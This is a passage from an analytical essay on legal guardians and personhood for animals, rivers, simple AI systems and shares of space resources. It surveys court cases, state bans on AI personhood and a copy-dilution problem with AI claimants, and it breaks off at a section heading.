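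The environment ministry did little better, preparing a case against Burbano without studying how a sudden move would affect a monkey that had lived with people all her life. Nuques Martínez therefore required officials to assess each animal before restricting its movement, though she did not require anyone to appoint a guardian. Officials must consider the animal's health, its attachment to its keeper and any signs of mistreatment, and show that no milder measure would protect it.

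Carmen Corral, who had also dissented in Los Cedros, objected that Burbano was using the courts to prolong an offence, since keeping the monkey without a permit was illegal. This is a fair complaint about the petition, but if Burbano had not filed it, the judges would probably never have examined how the ministry treated Estrellita.

### Happy and the Colorado elephants

In the United States, the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group of lawyers, has sought habeas corpus for chimpanzees and elephants in several states. Its best-known client is Happy, an Asian elephant who had lived at the Bronx Zoo for some 45 years when New York's highest court heard her case. The Project wanted to move her to a sanctuary from the zoo, where she lived apart from the only other elephant because the two didn't get on. In a 2005 experiment, Happy used a mirror to find and touch a mark on her head, which suggests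 that she recognised herself.

The court refused in June 2022, by five votes to two. DiFiore, in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. James J. Breheny*, gave several reasons for the majority:

- Habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, so an elephant's intelligence doesn't matter.
- The Project was asking for a transfer from one confinement to another, whereas habeas corpus is for immediate release.
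- Animals can't take on legal duties in return for rights.
- A ruling for Happy would threaten farming, medical research and pet ownership, and courts had no clear standard for deciding who may sue on an animal's behalf.

The argument about duties is the weakest, because a newborn can't take on duties either. DiFiore answered by comparing whole species, but that makes the newborn's rights depend on what other humans can do. The lack of a standard for who may sue is a more serious problem, and the Project's own evidence illustrated it. Its experts described elephants in general and didn't assess Happy's circumstances. The zoo's chief vet, who had a stake in the outcome but knew Happy, said that the elephant was healthy and that a move would cause her substantial stress.

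Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that the courts had dismissed the case before anyone could find out whether Happy would be better off elsewhere. He also pointed out that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court voted 6–0 to reject a similar petition for five elderly African elephants. Berkenkotter (2025), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, relied mainly on the wording of the state's habeas corpus law, which applies to "any person". The Nonhuman Rights Project (2025) asked for a rehearing, arguing that judges should not let a legislature limit such an old safeguard of liberty.

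The trial judge in Colorado had also found that the Project could not be the elephants' next friend, because it hadn't shown that it was better placed than the zoo to speak for them. This reason matters more for guardianship. The zoo's staff no doubt know the elephants much better, but the zoo was also the defendant. The test lets the party accused of harming an animal remain its spokesman unless a challenger can prove that it knows the animal better. The Project also has its own interest in the case, since it wants a precedent. A vet or elephant specialist with no tie to either side could be the kind of disinterested next friend that the Privy Council wanted in *Mullick*.

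American courts have not changed their position since. *Animal Rights Group Loses Michigan Supreme Court Bid to Free Chimpanzees* (Coleman, 2026) reported in August that Michigan's highest court had declined to hear a case about zoo chimpanzees, though Justice Elizabeth Welch would have heard it. In October a Pennsylvania appeals court refused to help five elephants owned by the Pittsburgh Zoo. In *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, Kunselman (2026) called them "chattels", meaning movable property, and agreed with the trial judge that any change should come from the legislature.

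Hawaii's Supreme Court heard the case of Mari and Vaigai, two elephants at the Honolulu Zoo, on 9 November 2026. *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Is Worthy Of Freedom From Captivity* (Angarone, 2026) reports that their lawyer asked only for a hearing on whether they can go free. Even granting that hearing would go further than any other state's highest court has gone.

### Cecilia, Kaavan and the animals of Haryana

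In November 2016, a court in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee who had been alone in a concrete enclosure at the city's zoo since her two companions died. Judge María Alejandra Mauricio declared her a "non-human legal person" and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil, where she arrived the following April. The judge relied partly on Argentina's constitutional right to a healthy environment, so her ruling rests on the community's rights as well as Cecilia's. Because the two sides had agreed on where Cecilia should go, the case is better evidence that a court can make such an order than that it could enforce one against a zoo that resisted.

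Sri Lanka gave the elephant Kaavan to Pakistan in 1985. He lived at Islamabad's zoo and had been alone since his companion died in 2012. In May 2020, in a case about him, the Islamabad High Court held that animals have legal rights. It described a right to live in surroundings that meet an animal's "behavioral, social and physiological needs" (quoted by Nuques Martínez). The case was an ordinary constitutional petition, not habeas corpus, and the opposing parties were the capital's wildlife board and the city authority that ran the zoo.

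The court ordered the removal of Kaavan and the zoo's other animals. Kaavan flew to a sanctuary in Cambodia that November. Two lions died while being moved, after handlers lit a fire in their enclosure to drive them into crates. Even when a judge finds that an animal has a right to a better home, the animal still depends on competent people to move it safely.

In 2019 Rajiv Sharma, the judge who wrote the Ganges rulings, went much further in *Karnail Singh v. State of Haryana*, a criminal case about the transport of cows. He declared the entire animal kingdom, including birds and fish, to be legal persons and made all citizens of Haryana their guardians, in the place of parents. Haryana has more than 25 million people, and many keep chickens or buffalo, so the guardians include farmers whose animals need protection from them. India's Supreme Court weakened the basis for such declarations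 in 2023, when it upheld state laws allowing bull-taming contests and said that no precedent gives animals fundamental rights.

### A lawyer in Zurich and volunteers in Connecticut

Two governments tried a more modest approach, providing someone to act for the animal in cruelty prosecutions. From 1992 to 2010 the Swiss canton of Zurich had a public lawyer for animals. The canton's government appointed the lawyer from candidates proposed by animal protection groups. The lawyer had the rights of an injured party, and so could read the files, question witnesses and appeal.

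The right to appeal was the main point of the office, because a farmer can challenge a fine that seems too high, but an animal can't challenge one that is too low. Antoine Goetschel, the last holder, handled roughly 150 to 200 cases a year. The most famous concerned a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. Goetschel argued that the struggle was cruel, but he lost the case.

In March 2010, 70.5 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require every canton to have a lawyer for animals. Opponents, including the federal government, thought that prosecutors and official vets could already do the job. A new national code of criminal procedure then let cantons give this role only to public authorities, and Zurich's veterinary office took it over in 2011. The office has expertise and a budget, but it also inspects farms, so it may be reluctant to pursue a case in which its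 own inspectors missed something.

Connecticut passed its version in response to the death of Desmond, a dog whose owner had starved, beaten and strangled him. A judge let the owner enter a programme that would leave him without a conviction. Under Desmond's Law, in force since October 2016, a judge may appoint a volunteer lawyer or supervised law student in cases about the welfare or custody of a cat or dog. The advocate can gather information, attend hearings and make recommendations. The advocate's role under the law is to represent "the interests of justice", so the animal isn't technically a client.

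In an early case, a law student opposed the same kind of programme for a man accused in a dogfighting case. The judge allowed it anyway, but barred him from keeping dogs for two years, as the student had suggested. Advocates have since appeared in dozens of cases. They probably save busy prosecutors a good deal of work, but it is hard to tell how much they change sentences without comparing these cases to similar ones that had no advocate.

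Zurich's animal lawyer had a right to appeal and a steady caseload, and so was a stronger guardian than Connecticut's advocates, who are unpaid and take part only when a judge appoints them. Both can only enforce existing cruelty laws, so neither can help an animal whose suffering is legal, such as a hen in a cage of the permitted size.

### Representatives who make the rules

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka wanted animals to have a voice when people write those laws. In *Zoopolis* (2011), they divided animals according to how they live with people:

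- Domesticated animals, such as dogs and cows, would be citizens of the society that bred them.
- Wild animals would form sovereign communities, with a claim to be left alone on their own territory. (Other theorists would let them own land.)
- Animals that live among people without being tame, such as pigeons and urban foxes, would be residents with a right to stay but few other claims.

Donaldson and Kymlicka propose that people who know domesticated animals well should represent them in public decisions, such as those about town planning and transport. They borrow the idea from work on people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often show what they want with help from someone who knows them well. Other representatives would speak for wild animals when people plan a road through their territory. Donaldson has since argued that representatives aren't enough, and that animals should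 share more public places, where people can see how they react.

The obvious objection is that representatives would voice their own views rather than the animals'. Suppose a parliament reserves a seat for pigs, and one candidate wants straw and more space while another wants to abolish pork. Experiments can show that pigs like straw and avoid the gas that many slaughterhouses use to stun them, but not whether a short, comfortable life that ends in slaughter is better for pigs than having no farmed pigs at all. On that question, the pigs' representative would be giving a personal opinion with the authority of someone who speaks for pigs. Donaldson and Kymlicka have already taken a side, since they don't think a society may eat animals that are its citizens.

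The best reply from supporters of guardians for animals is that leaving animals unrepresented isn't neutral either. Farmers, retailers and consumers all help write the rules for pigs, and each has a reason to give little weight to the pigs' need for straw. Elected politicians also voice their own views, as guardians might, although the people they represent can vote them out.

An office with narrower powers would avoid much of the difficulty. Its holder could submit evidence about what animals choose and avoid, require ministers to answer it in writing, and go to court if they don't. Voters would still decide whether to farm pigs at all, but they would at least have the evidence when they did.

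### Hippos in the Magdalena

Unlike the candidates to represent the pigs, guardians for wild animals may disagree about whom they represent, because what is good for a forest or river can kill some of the animals in it.

In the 1980s the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar brought four hippos to his ranch in Colombia. Their descendants spread into the basin of the Magdalena, one of the rivers whose rights Colombian courts have recognised. In 2023 the government put their number at 169. The hippos threaten local people, compete with manatees and foul the water with dung that feeds algae. A guardian for the river would have good reason to want them removed. The government's plans have included sterilising some, sending some abroad and killing others.

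A Colombian lawyer sued in 2020 to prevent a cull of hippos. The next year a federal court in Ohio treated the hippos as "interested persons" so that their lawyers could question two American experts on animal contraception. Nobody opposed the request, which concerned only gathering evidence. The Colorado judges evidently didn't count this as recognition of personhood, since they wrote that no American court had recognised any nonhuman species as a legal person.

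The hippos' guardian can truthfully say that each hippo wants to live and none chose to come, and the river's guardian can truthfully say that the hippos are damaging the river. The two guardians could agree on everything a cull would achieve and still want different things, because they represent different wards.

Ecuador's judges settled this kind of conflict in advance. Nuques Martínez wrote that judges must consider each animal as part of a population, a community and an ecosystem, and that officials may control species that endanger the ecosystem's balance, so the ecosystem generally takes priority when the two directly conflict.

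The animals' guardian can still do useful work by finding alternatives to killing, as a dispute in Scotland shows. People had released a few hedgehogs on the island of South Uist in the 1970s, and their descendants were eating the eggs of wading birds. The government's conservation agency began killing the hedgehogs in 2003. Animal welfare groups caught hedgehogs and took them to the mainland instead, which the agency at first thought would be crueller than a quick death. It stopped the cull in 2007, after research showed that relocated hedgehogs could do well. The birds' defenders still wanted the hedgehogs off the islands, and relocation could achieve that without killing them.

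A similar intervention in Italy went badly. In 1997 officials began a pilot project to remove American grey squirrels, which displace the native red squirrel, from a wood in Piedmont. Animal rights groups took them to court, and the project stopped. An appeals court cleared the officials in 2000, but by then the grey squirrels had spread too far to eradicate.

Delay can also harm the species whose guardian asks for it. If 169 hippos increase by 10 percent a year, there will be about 440 after ten years. A guardian who holds up sterilisation to protect the animals' bodily integrity may leave a later government with more than twice as many to kill. The hippos' guardian should probably press for early contraception, which the lawyers in the Ohio case were investigating.

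### Choosing the ward

These cases suggest that lawmakers should choose the ward to suit the decision being made. An individual animal is a sensible ward when people already control its life, as they did with Happy and Kaavan. Its guardian can observe it, call a vet and compare one home with another. This wouldn't work in a forest, where nobody could represent every beetle and a mouse's guardian would have grounds to object to the owls that hunt it.

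Wild animals are usually more practical to represent as a population. A guardian for a herd of caribou can follow it across a border and object to a pipeline on its route, which the guardian of a single valley can't. But a population, unlike its members, has no point of view, so its guardian needs a written purpose, as a river's does, such as keeping at least 5,000 caribou. Success for the population also doesn't guarantee that its members live well, since a herd can grow while many of its calves starve.

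An ecosystem is the better ward when the place itself is threatened, as in Los Cedros. Its guardian will sometimes have to support killing animals, so it should not also represent those animals. One office with both duties would have the same kind of conflict as Uttarakhand's advocate general. Two guardians can each argue for one ward without that conflict, while a court or ministry decides between them under a priority that lawmakers have set.

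The choice between a guardian for the species and one for the individual animal would have mattered even for Estrellita. A guardian for Ecuador's woolly monkeys, which are endangered and breed slowly, would have cared most that a female had spent 18 years where she couldn't have young. By 2019 that guardian could have done little except discourage further captures. A guardian for Estrellita herself might have asked for a gradual move, with someone she knew beside the cage.

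## Guardians for simple AI systems

Guardianship for a piece of software would differ in two ways from what it would have been for Estrellita, a monkey. The guardian might have thousands of identical wards, and their preferences would have come from the company that sells them.

In this section, a simple AI system is one that can't form its own claims or instruct a representative. Examples include a spam filter, a program that looks for tumours in scans, and a computer simulation of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells. The leading AI systems of 2026 are not simple in this sense, because they work as agents on tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and could probably write to a lawyer if someone let them. If anyone owes such a system anything, its position is closer to that of an adult whom the courts refuse to hear than to that of a river.

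### Why appoint a guardian at all

People who want guardians or legal personhood for AI usually have one of two reasons. Some think a system might have welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. Others think it would be useful for the system to hold money in its own name, for example to pay people injured by a driverless car. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly distinguishes between inherent and instrumental legal personality.

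These aims call for different guardians. A guardian who protects a system's welfare must be loyal to the system, even against its owner. A guardian who manages an injury fund works for accident victims, although the fund is in the system's name. The fact that a program might feel pain does not justify giving it money, nor does the need for an injury fund justify stopping anyone from deleting the program.

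### From rivers to robots

In *Rights for Robots* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Gellers connected AI to environmental law most directly. He studied court cases on animals and nature from around the world and argued that some intelligent machines could qualify for rights in a similar way. He applied the argument to robot pets and humanoid sex robots.

Giving a robot dog a legal guardian is plausible in law, since a parliament that can make a river a legal person can do the same for a robot dog. But a guardian whose ward has no interests of its own has to rely on a written purpose, so it matters who writes it. The iwi and the Crown negotiated the Whanganui's purpose over many years, while a robot dog's would probably be written by its manufacturer.

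The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned against AI personhood in 2017. The European Parliament had just suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant saw no moral need for this and expected owners to use such persons to escape liability. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites their warning that powerful people could exploit the new status.

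Making an AI system a legal person could shield its owner from paying for the damage it does. Governments got similar protection from the International Tin Council, which they had set up to stabilise the price of tin. The Council ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court held in 1989 that it was a legal person separate from its member states, so its creditors couldn't collect from them. A firm could deliberately do the same by making its delivery robot a legal person with $10,000 in the bank. If the robot then did $1 million of damage, the victims would get one cent for each dollar they lost.

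In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think lawmakers can avoid such results by choosing which rights and duties personhood includes. Like Kurki, they regard personhood as divisible, so an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote. Lawmakers could also require it to carry insurance or a registered fund. This idea is modelled on the *peculium*, a sum that Roman slave owners gave enslaved people to trade with. An owner's liability was limited to the value of that sum, so the idea helps victims only if regulators make the fund big enough.

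Leibo and colleagues worry mainly about AI agents whose owners have died or can't be found. They compare these agents to ships, which a court can seize and sell when the owner is abroad or hiding behind shell companies. The comparison doesn't fit simple systems well. A ship is valuable and can only be in one place at a time, but a court that seizes one copy of a program gets something nearly worthless while the other copies keep running. The threat of losing money also can't deter a spam filter. If a simple system without an owner does harm, officials can switch it off.

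Leibo and colleagues also give an example much closer to the Whanganui case. A family consults a chatbot built from a dead relative's diaries, messages and videos, and after several decades comes to regard it as an ancestor. The family might then feel a duty to look after the chatbot, as Whanganui Iwi feel a duty to look after their river.

But nobody designed the river to win the iwi's affection, while a company may well charge the family a monthly fee for its chatbot. Leibo and colleagues point out that developers decide how human a system seems and have commercial reasons to make it seem more human. People also get attached to machines rather easily. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to their units' Packbot robots, and even risked their lives for them, while knowing that the robots couldn't suffer. The family could in any case keep its chatbot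 running through a purpose trust, where the law allows one, without making it a legal person.

### Acting on a small chance

The argument from welfare rests on uncertainty. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious, or will be agents in a way that matters morally. They wanted AI companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies, which is far less than giving the systems property. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have inner experiences of any kind within ten years.

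Much of this discussion concerns advanced systems. A simple system is hardly an agent, so the only reason to give it a guardian would be the possibility that it is conscious. That possibility is tiny for a spam filter. It is harder to judge for a simulated worm, because people disagree about whether real worms feel anything.

A large number of copies also strengthens the argument less than it seems to. Suppose that a program has a 1 percent chance of being conscious and that a million identical copies are running. The expected number of conscious copies is 10,000, but identical copies are presumably all conscious or all not. A guardian who spends money on their comfort therefore has a 99 percent chance of helping nobody and a 1 percent chance of helping a million. The spending may still be worthwhile if the amount is small, but these odds are a poor basis for giving each copy its own property.

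New work has mostly concentrated on more capable systems. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points to companies, trusts, the Atrato and the Whanganui as evidence that legal personhood has spread for practical reasons, and proposes an arrangement for AI systems that function autonomously. (It also mentions an orangutan whom an Argentine court recognised as a person in 2015. Liebman notes that an appeals court vacated that part of the ruling.)

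*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that balancing rights and following due process can reconcile rights for AI with safety. It suggests looking for measurable signs of AI personhood, comparable to human birth. If a simple system ever met such a test, it would need someone to speak for it in any hearing about switching it off. But births are slow and easy to count, while developers can copy an AI system in seconds. Unlike parents, developers can also build in the signs if they know which ones officials are looking for.

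### Copying, editing and switching off

Software lacks three features that make it easier to appoint a guardian for the Whanganui. The Whanganui is a single river, it existed long before anyone proposed a guardian for it, and no company can have another one made.

If a company runs one model on 500 computers, the ward might be the stored file, each of the 500 running programs, or all of them together. Scientists disagree about how many subspecies of tiger exist, but they are classifying animals that already exist, whereas the number of running programs could double while officials are still deciding how to count them.

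A guardian would also find it hard to learn what a program prefers. Mason's experiment with the weighted doors was informative because nobody had designed the mink to push doors to reach a pool. A developer can train a program to work to obtain almost anything, including more of the developer's own products, and can make it print complaints or stop printing them. If a program behaves as though it likes its conditions, its guardian can't tell whether they suit it or the developer altered it to accept them.

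A program's maker can save it and restart it unchanged years later, so switching it off isn't quite like killing an animal. Deleting every copy comes closer, but keeping one is usually cheap. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

The developer is a poor choice of guardian because it owns the system, profits from it and can rewrite it. Its bias could go either way. It would have a reason to deny that its systems feel anything if protecting them cost money, and a reason to insist that they are persons if each system came with property or could be blamed for accidents. Yet courts might still favor the developer. The Colorado judge asked whether the Nonhuman Rights Project or the zoo was better placed to speak for the elephants, and a developer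 would nearly always win that comparison because it holds the code and the records.

### Nine thousand new claimants

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people share 1,000 units of a resource equally. The rules then change to admit AI systems on the same terms, and a firm registers 9,000 copies of a simple program as wards and controls their guardian. Each of the 10,000 claimants now holds 0.1 units, so the people hold 100 units between them and the firm directs the other 900.

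More generally, a firm that registers k copies alongside n people directs k/(n + k) of the total:

| Copies registered | Units per claimant | Units held by the 1,000 people | Firm directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 50% |
| 9,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 90% |
| 99,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 99% |

Copying a system costs almost nothing, so rival firms can do it too. If the first firm has 9,000 copies and a second firm adds 90,000, the first firm's share falls from 90 percent to 9 percent, and the people are left with 1 percent.

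Requiring the guardian to spend the money only on the wards wouldn't prevent this, because programs need electricity, servers and maintenance, and the firm can sell all of these to the guardian at a profit.

Liebman warns that a programmer might one day create billions of conscious beings with a few keystrokes. If these beings could vote, the companies or governments that controlled them could swing elections. But giving them no rights could also be a moral disaster if they suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposes a moratorium on research that could create such beings.

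Companies are nearly as easy to create in large numbers as copies of software, but nobody can take over a town's budget by registering 9,000 of them, because a company receives nothing merely for existing. It owns only what people put into it or what it earns. The danger in the illustration comes from promising an equal share to every member of a group that anyone can enlarge.

### Possible repairs

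Lawmakers could give one share to each type of system instead of to each copy. The 9,000 copies would then count as a single claimant with just under one unit. But the firm could alter a few numbers in each copy and present the results as 9,000 types. Officials might then count only models trained from scratch. This would work fairly well for the largest models, which are very expensive to train, but badly for simple ones, which a student can train on a laptop.

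Registration would help expose the scheme. Leibo and colleagues want registrars to record where AI agents come from, so that an agent can't escape a penalty by cloning itself under a new identity. The same records could show that 9,000 applications had come from one firm.

A fixed pool would protect people better. If lawmakers set aside 10 of the 1,000 units for all AI systems together, each person keeps 0.99 units however many copies anyone makes. Firms could still make copies to claim more of the pool, but any gain would come out of other firms' shares. The drawback is that if the systems do have welfare, a million of them would get no more in total than a single system would.

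The developer has little to gain from registering copies if an outside body appoints the guardian and the guardian can buy servers from anyone. A river's guardian needs similar independence from ministers. Even with an independent guardian, an enthusiast who registered 9,000 copies out of sincere concern would leave the people with 100 units. The guardian would also need a legal right to inspect the system, since the developer could otherwise refuse to show how it works.

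Giving simple AI systems legal protections but no property seems the most promising way to fix the problem of safeguarding their welfare. Cruelty laws already protect dogs, which own nothing. Lawmakers could require a developer to save a copy of a system before deleting it, or to get an outside review before training one with signals that might work like pain. Each extra copy would then add to the firm's duties without reducing anyone else's share. If the rules cost 0.01 units per copy, 9,000 copies would cost the firm 90 units, whereas the equal-share rule gave it control of 900.

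A firm facing such costs would probably say that its programs feel nothing, so someone else has to judge the evidence. The United Kingdom has a standing committee that advises on animal sentience as the science develops, and a similar body could do this for AI. A guardian could then have a narrow role, like that of Zurich's lawyer for animals, with the right to read the files and appeal. Insurance in the owner's name is a simpler way to provide money for injuries, and it leaves the owner liable for whatever the insurance doesn't cover.

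### States that rule it out

Some American states have excluded AI from personhood, often together with rivers and animals, although by Liebman's account no jurisdiction had recognised an AI system as a legal person, with the doubtful exception of Saudi Arabia. In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that a robot called Sophia had become a citizen, but it never released documents to confirm this.

Idaho acted first, in 2022. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". According to Liebman, the first version of the bill said "animals", which would have included human beings, and made no exception for companies. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, fixed both problems. She called the bill "proactive" and knew of no attempt in Idaho to give any of these things personhood. Her examples from elsewhere included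 a planned robot brothel in Texas and the Argentine orangutan, who Nichols wrongly believed had kept legal personhood after moving to Florida.

Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) stops any "governmental entity" from granting or recognising the legal personhood of eleven things, which fall into three groups:

- **Made things:** "artificial intelligence", "an inanimate object" and "real property", which the Utah Code defines as buildings and other structures fixed to land.
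- **Natural features:** "a body of water", "land", "atmospheric gases", "weather" and "an astronomical object".
- **Living things:** "a plant", "a nonhuman animal" and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being".

Under Utah's ban, courts, agencies, local governments and the legislature itself can't recognize the Moon as a legal person, though a later legislature could repeal the ban.

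The Nonhuman Rights Project sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that lawmakers may not dictate legal conclusions to judges. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case that May because it considered the dispute unsuitable for a court to decide. The Regulatory Review still described the case as pending in June 2026.

North Dakota lawmakers removed a ban on AI personhood from a bill before passing it in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person", Liebman explains. Lists of these laws still often include the state, as does Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Tennessee's April 2026 law also defines "person". According to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation, it excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the term in the state's code, but doesn't list rivers or animals.

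Other states have considered similar bills. Missouri's *HB 721* repeats Utah's categories, including astronomical objects, and The Regulatory Review found the same categories in bills from Washington and South Carolina. Washington's bill came three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, so AI was probably not its main target.

In March 2026, Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for a bill that covered only AI. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, had said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (HPPR, 2026) reports that by June Maynard was talking about reintroducing some of his ideas in new versions, which suggests that the bill had failed. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare that no AI system is conscious or self-aware. *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November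 that the state was unlikely to pass any substantial AI rules in 2026.

The votes in Idaho and Utah mostly followed party lines. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the two laws and 5 against, and 3 Democratic votes for and 34 against. Personhood for AI alone seems to divide the parties less. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, is proposing a law under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability. The liability provision addresses a worry close to the one Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had about owners.

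A ban on personhood prevents the scheme with the 9,000 copies, and it probably leaves room for protections that don't include property rights, since cruelty laws in Utah protect animals that aren't legal persons. Ohio's bill would be harder to combine with such protections, because they would depend on AI systems being sentient, and the bill declares in advance that they aren't. The Regulatory Review's essay proposes that laws of this kind expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them, or that a major scientific finding trigger a review. Either would be a small burden, given how fast AI is changing.

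The case for including lakes and rivers in these laws is much weaker. During the debate in Utah, Representative Norm Thurston said that giving animals the rights of a person creates "a whole morass of problems", such as guardianship. For software, those problems are serious and mostly unsolved. But residents who opposed the bill wanted personhood for the Great Salt Lake. Unlike software, a lake cannot be copied, and by then New Zealand had had a working guardian for a river for more than six years. One of these residents told lawmakers about a survey in which 60 percent of Utahns at least somewhat supported protecting the lake through rights of nature.

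## Guardians for shares of resources in space

When New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person, power companies, farmers and councils already had rights in it, and they kept nearly all of them. Hardly anyone owns anything in space yet. If governments ever divide up its resources, they could set aside a share for animals or simple AI systems before other claimants have holdings to defend.

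### What there is to divide

The cosmic endowment is the matter, energy and space that a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach and use. It is limited because the universe is expanding, and galaxies beyond a certain distance recede too fast for a probe launched today to ever reach them, even at almost the speed of light.

Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* puts the number of reachable stars at about 4 × 10²⁰. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's range is 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰, depending largely on how fast space probes can travel. According to a wiki entry by Pablo (2022), Bostrom thinks these stars could support a total of around 10³⁵ human beings, or 10⁵⁸ digital minds. Another philosopher, Toby Ord, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that roughly one part in five billion becomes unreachable each year. All these figures assume that people can build probes that survive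 the journey, and that nobody else got there first.

A country or company that grabs unowned resources in the solar system could turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting one. *How to Make the Future Better*, from Forethought, a research group that includes the philosopher William MacAskill, gives this as a reason to care now about how those resources are divided. The lead may be large. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity. Beyond the solar system, the first division might never change if a settled star is easier to defend than to conquer.

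Others are less sure that anyone can influence this. Fin Moorhouse writes in 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* that early work could help, but that it is much less clear how to make a real difference here than on other problems. *On owning galaxies* casts doubt on whether today's property rights will survive advanced AI. If they don't, a guardian's share would be worth no more than anyone else's.

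### What the law allows

Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars "national appropriation" of the Moon and other celestial bodies by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It doesn't mention companies or material dug up there. *Star Wars*, a paper from the left-wing British think tank Common Wealth, argues that until recently lawyers read the article as banning all ownership of space resources. Practice was looser, and in 1993 Sotheby's auctioned specks of Moon soil from a Soviet probe for $442,500.

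A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles, also treat extraction as compatible with Article II. According to Jardine's *Lunar Takes #2*, 76 countries have signed the Accords, although only five countries have ever landed on the Moon. The 1979 Moon Agreement instead calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

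A UN working group is drafting non-binding principles on space resources. In October 2025 governments still disagreed about a sentence stating that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (Ünüvar, 2026) describes a tidier draft from September 2026, which governments can still change. Without waiting for governments to agree, the White House proclaimed in November that the solar system is open to "the establishment of a permanent presence by American citizens", as quoted in *How do we settle the final frontier?* (Salter, 2026).

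Under the American reading, a guardian could own a tank of lunar water but not the crater it came from, the reverse of the Whanganui's position. Nobody has the authority to divide up the stars, so any share for a ward would need a new treaty or something stronger.

### Who counts as a claimant

*On Environmental Justice, Part II* sets out the simplest rule for natural resources, equal division. If Adam and Ben are the only people in a world with 200 identical units, each gets 100. If a sheep also counts as a claimant, each of the three gets about 67, so someone must decide who the claimants are before the resources can be divided.

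Several proposals treat people as the claimants. *Splitting the sun equally* would give each person a fraction of the Sun's energy to assign to large projects. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments handle superintelligent AI well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the forecasters moved its auctions of galaxies out of the main text because they feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

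*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes that plan as giving people claims to space that they may sell. The essay predicts that the rich will buy them up, as happened after Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. It proposes a ban on selling claims, leasing them for a thousand years or using them as collateral. It also proposes leaving most of space undivided at first and assigning it in stages, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds.

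A ban on selling shares and a later round of allocation would both suit a claimant that cannot act even better than they would suit a person. The ban would prevent a guardian from betraying its ward by selling the ward's share, and the later round would let lawmakers add claimants they had overlooked.

The AI 2040 plan covers animals and digital minds mainly by limiting what owners may do. *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion of the scenario, mentions rules against slavery and torture, which would presumably protect any being that can suffer. The forecasters accept that working out exactly what these rules cover may take a superintelligent AI.

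*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers digital minds with much stronger claims to resources than any human has, for example because they get far more well-being from each unit. Such minds could also make society vastly richer. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes the resulting compromise, in which digital minds get nearly everything and humans keep a small part of a much larger total. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) adds that digital minds may differ too much from humans for current norms to apply to them unchanged.

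Many of these minds could speak for themselves, so the compromise doesn't settle much for claimants that can't, such as a spam filter or a hen. Moret's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should aim for explicitly includes both animals and digital minds. An earlier idea was that such an AI should do what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and Moret would extend this to every sentient being. That is substituted judgment on a very large scale, and it has the usual weakness, since nobody knows what a hen would want if she understood more.

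### Trustees for the Moon

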